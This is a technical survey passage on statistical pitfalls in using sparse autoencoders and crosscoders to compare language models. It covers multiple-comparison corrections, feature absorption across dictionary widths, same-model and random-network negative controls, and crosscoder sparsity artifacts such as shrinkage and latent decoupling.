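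Narrow SAEs lack some concepts and wide ones combine others, so Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. Their experiments covered only GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, with at most 98,304 features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives a geometric reason why widening might never produce such a set. Some concepts, such as the months of the year, occupy a ring in the activation space instead of a single direction. If an SAE can use only one direction at a time to represent points on a full circle, halving the error takes about twice as many directions. A wider SAE can therefore keep dividing the ring into smaller pieces.

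### Repeating the ranking at several widths

Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. If a ranking uses the width whose top features look best, that choice is another round of selection, so the correction has to cover every width tried. This barely raises the cut-off. The seven Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 have 2,080,768 features in total, and the Bonferroni cut-off for that many tests is 5.6 standard errors, compared with 5.5 for the widest SAE alone. The reader model has to process the responses only once, because all seven SAEs use the same activations.

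Using SAEs of several widths can reveal differences spread over a broad concept, in the narrow SAEs, as well as differences that cancel within it, in the wide ones. As with several seeds, seeing the same difference at several widths adds no evidence that it isn't due to chance. Using several widths also leaves more features to label and merge before anyone can write hypotheses.

### Testing groups of features

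A researcher can instead test related features as a group. The simplest test records whether any feature in the group fired on a response. For the feature that split into four equal parts, the group fires on 4% of model B's responses and 16% of model A's, so the difference returns to 12 percentage points, or 8.9 standard errors.

The researcher must group features without using information about which model wrote which response. Otherwise, the researcher could group features that happen to favor the same model, and their chance differences would add up to a large one. It is safer to group features that have similar directions or tend to fire on the same passages in other text.

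Poorly chosen groups lose this advantage. Suppose the group also contains 12 unrelated features, each firing independently on 2.5% of both models' responses. The group now fires on 29% of B's responses and 38% of A's. Because of the added noise, this difference of about 9 points is only 4.2 standard errors, slightly fewer than for one of the four parts alone.

Counting how often any member of the group fires also hides differences in opposite directions, as the broad mathematics feature did. Summing the squares of the members' differences, each measured in standard errors, avoids this. Four members that each differ by 4.3 standard errors give a total of 74. If the members are independent, a group of four needs about 37 to pass a Bonferroni correction for 262,144 groups. If they are correlated, a permutation test can supply the threshold. A significant total shows that the two models differ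 somewhere in the group, but it doesn't show which feature differs or in which direction.

Testing groups does not require giving up the single features. Adding 262,144 group tests to 1,048,576 feature tests barely changes the cut-off.

Absorption makes the right groups hard to find. A general feature and the specific one that has absorbed it may point in quite different directions, and by definition the general feature does not fire when the specific one fires in its place. Grouping features by direction or by shared firing could therefore miss the pair. In the earlier example, counting an offer of help whenever either feature fired would have given 40% for both models and removed the false difference.

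### Nested and hierarchical SAEs

Some SAEs learn broad and narrow features together. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, with widths *m*<sub>1</sub> < *m*<sub>2</sub> < … < *m*<sub>K</sub>. Its reconstruction loss is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m_k}\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m_k}$ is the reconstruction from the first *m*<sub>k</sub> features alone. The smallest dictionary has to represent the word "short" without help from features added later. If the feature for "short" comes later, the general feature for words starting with S has a reason to keep firing.

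According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this design substantially reduced splitting and absorption on a standard benchmark but did not eliminate them, and its reconstruction was competitive. Jin and colleagues, however, consider the loss in reconstruction a real drawback. They propose keeping ordinary training and adding a penalty that discourages an SAE from dividing one concept between features with similar directions. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs too.

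*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE that assigns narrow features to broader parents and lets each narrow feature fire only if its parent does. The parent therefore fires whenever any of its children does, so a difference spread over four children also appears in the parent. A researcher could test the parents first and then only the children of those that pass, but this would miss the algebra and geometry differences, which cancel in the parent. Testing both levels at once avoids that problem but requires a slightly higher cut-off.

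Cao and colleagues also show that unrelated features can fire together. In one of their SAEs, a feature for times and dates was weakly active whenever another feature fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". A comparison that records only whether a feature fired would count these weak activations, so if model A wrote more about politics, the feature for times and dates would rise in the ranking too. Requiring a minimum activation to count a firing would reduce the problem.

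Dalili and Mahdavi replace single directions with small groups of directions that the SAE switches on or off together. In Mistral-7B, they selected 77 features that responded to the names of months from an ordinary SAE, and eight such groups from theirs. These groups could serve as ready-made units for group testing. In GPT-2, their SAE showed less absorption but reconstructed the activations less well.

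### Use in model comparisons

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) repeated its analysis of Gemma-3-27B at other widths and reached the same result, but it studied feature labels rather than model comparisons. Jiang and colleagues and Kempf and colleagues both used a Llama SAE with 65,536 features for their model comparisons. Jiang and colleagues' later experiments with Gemma SAEs also changed the reader model, so they don't isolate the effect of width.

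Jiang and colleagues' method already groups features informally, because the language model that writes the hypotheses can merge overlapping ones. This can restore a broad concept from several narrow features. But the merging came after the ranking had reduced the dictionary to 200 features, so it could not recover a concept whose features had all missed the list. Grouping features before the cut would fix this.

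Nested SAEs are already available for such work. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, a collection for the Gemma 3 models that includes Matryoshka SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the collection to study fine-tuning, a task close to comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy. To test whether nesting improves a ranking, a researcher would have to run the same responses through a nested SAE and an ordinary SAE of the same width, then compare how many of each SAE's hypotheses hold up on new responses.

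## Running the method where there is nothing to find

A negative control runs a method on a case where it should find nothing. The permutation test uses the same idea, but it usually covers only the feature counts, not the later steps in which language models label the features, write hypotheses and judge them. Each of those steps can add false findings. For example, a language model asked for up to ten differences between two sets of responses will probably list some even when there are none.

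A researcher can test the whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. Two batches of responses from one model to the same prompts differ only because text generation is random, so any feature the method reports as different between them is a false positive.

### Comparing a model with itself

The control takes four steps:

1. Collect two responses to every prompt from each model, with the same settings. Mix the requests for the two batches, because a company may update its model between one batch and the next.
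2. Run the real comparison on the first batch from model A and the first from model B.
3. Run the same procedure on A's two batches, and again on B's. Keep the cutoffs, the relabelling, the instructions for writing hypotheses and the judge, and don't tell any of the language models that this is a control.
4. Count the features above the cutoff and the hypotheses that the judge confirms.

With 1,000 prompts, this requires 2,000 extra responses. If the real comparison tests its hypotheses on held-out prompts, the control must do so too.

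Let *R*(*t*) be the number of features whose difference exceeds *t* in the real comparison, and $\bar V(t)$ the average number in the control runs. The estimated false discovery rate is

$$\widehat{FDR}(t) = \frac{\bar V(t)}{R(t)} .$$

Suppose each of 65,536 features fires on 10% of responses, independently of the others, and a feature's firings in two batches from the same model have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts. With 1,000 prompts, a control run comparing those batches would produce about 100 features whose firing rates differ by more than 3 percentage points, and about two that differ by more than 4. If the real comparison produces 400 features above the 3-point cutoff and 250 above the 4-point cutoff, the estimated share of false positives is 25% at the lower cutoff and under 1% at the higher one.

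The same ratio works for written hypotheses. If the judge confirms eight hypotheses in the real comparison and an average of one per control run, about one of the eight is probably false. This estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because true differences take some of the ten places on the list in the real comparison, leaving fewer for chance differences, which can fill all ten in a control run.

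One control run is not enough, because correlated features can make the number of false hypotheses low in one run and high in the next. If false hypotheses arise independently, a single run that produces none is compatible with a true average of up to three per run, at 95% confidence. If five independent runs all produced none, that limit would fall to 0.6.

A low count can also mean that the method rarely finds anything. A positive control, in which the researcher builds in a known difference, shows whether the method can detect it. Jiang and colleagues ran such a control with casual and imaginative tones.

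### Randomness in the responses and in the choice of prompts

A same-model comparison can underestimate the noise in a real one. Let $p_i^A$ and $p_i^B$ be the probabilities that a feature fires on each model's response to prompt *i*. For *n* prompts, the variance of the frequency difference is

$$\frac{2\,E[p_i^A(1-p_i^A)]}{n}$$

when A is compared with itself, and

$$\frac{E[p_i^A(1-p_i^A)] + E[p_i^B(1-p_i^B)] + \mathrm{Var}(p_i^A - p_i^B)}{n}$$

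when A is compared with B. The extra term appears because the models may react differently to particular prompts, even if they use the feature equally often overall. In the example above, the standard error of the control is 0.95 points. If the prompts that tend to set off the feature in A are unrelated to those that do so in B, the standard error of the real comparison is 1.3 points.

The problem is worst when a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Its two batches are then identical, so the control shows no differences, even though a different thousand prompts could change the real ranking considerably.

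The control is therefore enough to show that two models differ on these 1,000 prompts, but not that they differ on prompts in general. To test the broader claim, the researcher can randomly swap the two models' labels within each prompt, as in a permutation test, and also run a few of the shuffled datasets through the labelling and judging steps.

### The dead salmon

Negative controls became well known in brain imaging after *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) described scanning a dead salmon. The researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found apparent brain activity related to the task.

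A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. Even at a threshold of 0.001, that many tests would give 130 false positives on average. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett wanted to encourage the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected results to correct them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks, replacing the salmon with a network that has random weights and has learned nothing. In one example, a version of the language model BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. At an uncorrected significance threshold of 0.05, some of its internal activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove these correlations.

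In the same example, a simple classifier, called a probe, predicted sentiment from the random network's activations better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not solve this problem, because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and a probe can learn from them which words go with positive reviews.

The paper therefore compares probes on a trained network with probes on 100 randomised copies. It calculates the p-value as in a permutation test, using the copies instead of shuffles. On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT were clearly better than guessing, but none were significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers were significantly better than those on the copies.

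A third test used the activations of Pythia-160M to predict the locations of named places. This time, the random copies kept the trained word representations, with only the layers above them randomised. Those representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The trained model's final layers predicted location better than the random copies did, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what the word representations contained.

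### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that beating a random network is a low bar. It proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, which requires the researcher to state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The best explanation *e* is the one with the lowest expected error,

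$$L_\mu(e) = E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big],$$

where *q* is a question drawn from the distribution *μ*, *q*(ℭ) is the true answer for the system ℭ, *S<sub>e</sub>*(*q*) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and *D* measures the gap between them. In a model comparison, each question could ask which model's response to a new prompt contains more tables. The explanation would be a written hypothesis, and the error would be the share of prompts on which it predicts the wrong model.

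Under this proposal, a researcher reports the remaining error, its uncertainty and the result of a suitable control. They also check whether several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In one of the paper's examples, two parts of a network both copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. Keeping either part alone reproduces the behaviour, so testing more inputs would never show which explanation is right. Forcing the first part on while the input is off does show this, because the output turns on, which would not happen if it depended only on the second part.

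Hypotheses about text can be just as hard to tell apart. "Asks more clarifying questions" and "ends more responses with a question" may fit the same 1,000 responses equally well, and distinguishing them requires prompts where they predict different results.

The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, from its reporting requirements. A feature ranking is exploratory in this sense, so the requirements apply mainly to the claims a researcher later bases on it.

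### Well-labeled features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. One version replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, another kept only the trained word representations, and a third was the model before training.

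Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each of 100 features from each SAE, then used the label to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature. In many settings, labels for features from the randomised models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

Another control gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so no word had a consistent representation. Label scores then fell almost to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect features with no pattern, but it does not distinguish patterns the network learned from patterns already present in the text.

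Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activated each feature. In the randomised models, features usually fired on one token or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which may mean they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average label score is not evidence that SAEs learn something from trained models. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

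A label on a random network's feature can be accurate. If the feature fires on the word "sorry" and its label describes that word, a comparison of two models' texts could use it to count apologies. But accurate labels on a random network's features undermine the claim that a well-labelled feature represents a concept the reader model learned. A researcher can check how much a comparison depends on learned concepts by repeating it with a randomised reader, although that requires training a new SAE on the randomised activations.

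### Sixteen rejected nulls and 405 features

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines what a researcher can conclude when a test rejects every null (here, an artificial case that the test should reject). The experiment used TopK SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, with 6,144 or 8,192 features and 32 active per token. Of the 1,200 text sequences, 60% were used for training the SAEs, 20% for scoring features and 20% for testing them.

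Each feature's concept was the next token that became most common, relative to its usual frequency, when the feature fired. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as common as usual. For each SAE, the researchers also scored four nulls:

- a random direction in the activations;
- the direction of the SAE's highest-scoring feature, with its coordinates shuffled;
- the same direction, unshuffled, with random noise added;
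- a feature that almost never fired.

None of the 16 nulls passed, and none scored above 1.2. The paper calls this a weak test, because adding noise cut the copied features' scores from 137–187 to about 1. Sixteen nulls is also a small number for an SAE with 6,144 features. If they were a random sample of meaningless features, the true pass rate could still be as high as 17%, which would be more than 1,000 features in an SAE of that size.

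The researchers then tested whether the features that passed helped the model predict their concepts. They took the 150 highest-scoring features from each SAE, subtracted each one's contribution from the model's activations and measured how much worse the predictions became. The test statistic was

$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{SE},$$

where Δ*L<sub>C</sub>* is the increase in prediction error where the concept token comes next, Δ*L*<sub>¬*C*</sub> is the increase elsewhere, and *SE* is the standard error of the difference between the two. A feature had support if *S<sub>f</sub>* exceeded 1.96 and removing it made predictions of the concept worse.

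Of the 600 features, 191 had concepts that were too rare in the test texts. For 118 of these, the concept was the same token, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article in the scoring texts and never in the test texts. Repetition in that one article was enough to give all 118 features a high score. Another four features lacked a suitable comparison feature, which left 405.

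The test supported 45% of these 405 features. It supported only 0.5% of comparison features that fired about as often and as strongly but had other concepts. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 29 to 58 percentage points. Chance explains little of this result, because 183 features passed the threshold of 1.96, and only about ten would be expected to pass if none had an effect. A high score was therefore useful evidence about a feature's role, but the test did not support more than half of the high-scoring features.

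Some of the unsupported features may have had effects that the test missed. To check its sensitivity, the researchers removed directions that should strongly affect the prediction of each concept. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of them. In Pythia-410M, removing these directions often harmed other predictions more than predictions of the concept, so the check could not validate the test. Activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65% of the 405 features, and 30% had support from neither intervention.

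After seeing their first results, the researchers revised parts of the analysis, including how they defined a concept and how they removed a feature. The first version had supported 46% of features and 7% of comparison features, so the main conclusion does not depend on the revisions.

### Crosscoders and features that seem exclusive to one model

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. Each feature has a single activation for both models but a separate direction in each. If a feature's direction in one model has zero length, the feature contributes nothing to reconstructing that model's activations, so researchers had considered it exclusive to the other model.

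Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version Google had trained for chat. For a feature with directions **d**<sup>base</sup> and **d**<sup>chat</sup>, they used the measure

$$\Delta_{norm} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}^{chat}\| - \|\mathbf{d}^{base}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}^{chat}\|, \|\mathbf{d}^{base}\|)}\right),$$

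which is 1 if the base direction has a length of zero and 0.5 if the two lengths are equal. In a crosscoder with the usual training penalty, 3,176 features scored above 0.9 and counted as "chat-only". Most of them also existed in the base model.

The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the sum of the feature's two lengths, which causes two kinds of error. One, complete shrinkage, occurs when the penalty reduces a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, and the penalty subtracts 0.3 from each. The chat strength falls to 0.7 and the base strength to zero, so Δ<sub>norm</sub> is 1 and the feature counts as chat-only. Without the penalty, Δ<sub>norm</sub> would have been 0.875, and the feature would not have counted as chat-only.

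In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. A shared feature with a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a length of 1, have the same total penalty and can reconstruct the activations equally well, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features with identical directions.

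In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also trace exclusive features to the penalty adding the two lengths. If the penalty used their combined length instead, it would be √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, for a shared feature and still 2 for two separate ones. They report that this version does not produce exclusive features, so it is unsuitable for finding real ones.

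Training with the usual penalty produced another bias. Features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated contexts. In simulations with known features, this happened when the dictionary had little spare capacity. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models, so an exclusive feature has to cover more contexts to be worth including. Reserving some features for shared concepts and penalizing them less made most of the exclusive features interpretable.

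### Latent Scaling

To find false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues developed a check called Latent Scaling. It takes the feature's direction in the chat model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{base} = \underset{\beta}{\mathrm{argmin}} \sum_i \|\beta f(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}^{chat} - \mathbf{h}^{base}(x_i)\|^2 .$$

Here *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the feature's activation on text *x<sub>i</sub>*, and **h**<sup>base</sup>(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the base model's activation. The same calculation for the chat model gives β<sup>chat</sup>. The ratio β<sup>base</sup>/β<sup>chat</sup> is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio would be 0.25, even though the crosscoder gives the base direction a length of zero.

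To distinguish the two errors, Minder and colleagues applied the check separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations and to the part it did not reconstruct. If the feature appears in the unreconstructed part, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other features are representing it, and the cause is decoupling. They counted a feature as truly chat-specific if the ratio was below 0.2 for the unreconstructed part and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. On 50 million tokens, most of the 3,176 features did not meet both thresholds.

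They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts instead of penalising their strength. Two separate features therefore count twice towards that number, while a shared one would count once. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the check.

Minder and colleagues got a similar result from an intervention. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran them through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. They did this for the 3,176 features with the highest Δ<sub>norm</sub> in each crosscoder. With BatchTopK, the half with the higher Δ<sub>norm</sub> closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the usual penalty, the higher half did no better than the lower half, but ranking by Latent Scaling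 identified the features that closed more of the gap.

Resampling the prompts would not have exposed the false chat-only features, because the lengths of their directions are fixed once training ends. Retraining would probably not have exposed them either, since every run would use the same penalty. Minder and colleagues found similar errors in crosscoders that other researchers had trained independently.

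Even a same-model control could miss errors caused by shrinkage. If a crosscoder learns from two identical copies of one model, every feature is equally strong in both, so the sparsity penalty shrinks the feature's two decoder directions equally. A better control would weaken some features in one copy without removing any, so that any feature that appeared exclusive to one copy would be a false positive.

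### Matching the control to the claim

A control should remove what the claim is about and keep everything else as close as possible to the real analysis.

| Claim | Suitable control | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two models write differently on these prompts | Two batches of responses from one model | As many confirmed hypotheses as in the real comparison |
| They write differently on prompts of this kind | Model labels swapped at random within each prompt | As many confirmed hypotheses as in the real comparison |
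| A label describes a concept the reader model learned | An SAE trained on a randomised reader | An equally good feature for the same concept |
| A feature helps a model predict its concept | Equally active features with other concepts | Equally large effects on that concept |
| A feature exists in only one model | Two copies of one model, with some features weakened in one | As many seemingly exclusive features |

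A same-model comparison is a weak test of whether feature labels are correct, because a mislabeled feature will fire about equally often in both batches. This control also cannot detect a length confound, because both batches have about the same average length.

A random network is little help in testing whether two models differ. An SAE trained on a randomised reader model would probably contain features for pipe and hyphen characters, like those that pointed Kempf and colleagues to the Gemini preview's tables. These features would probably lead to the same hypothesis, which would still be correct.
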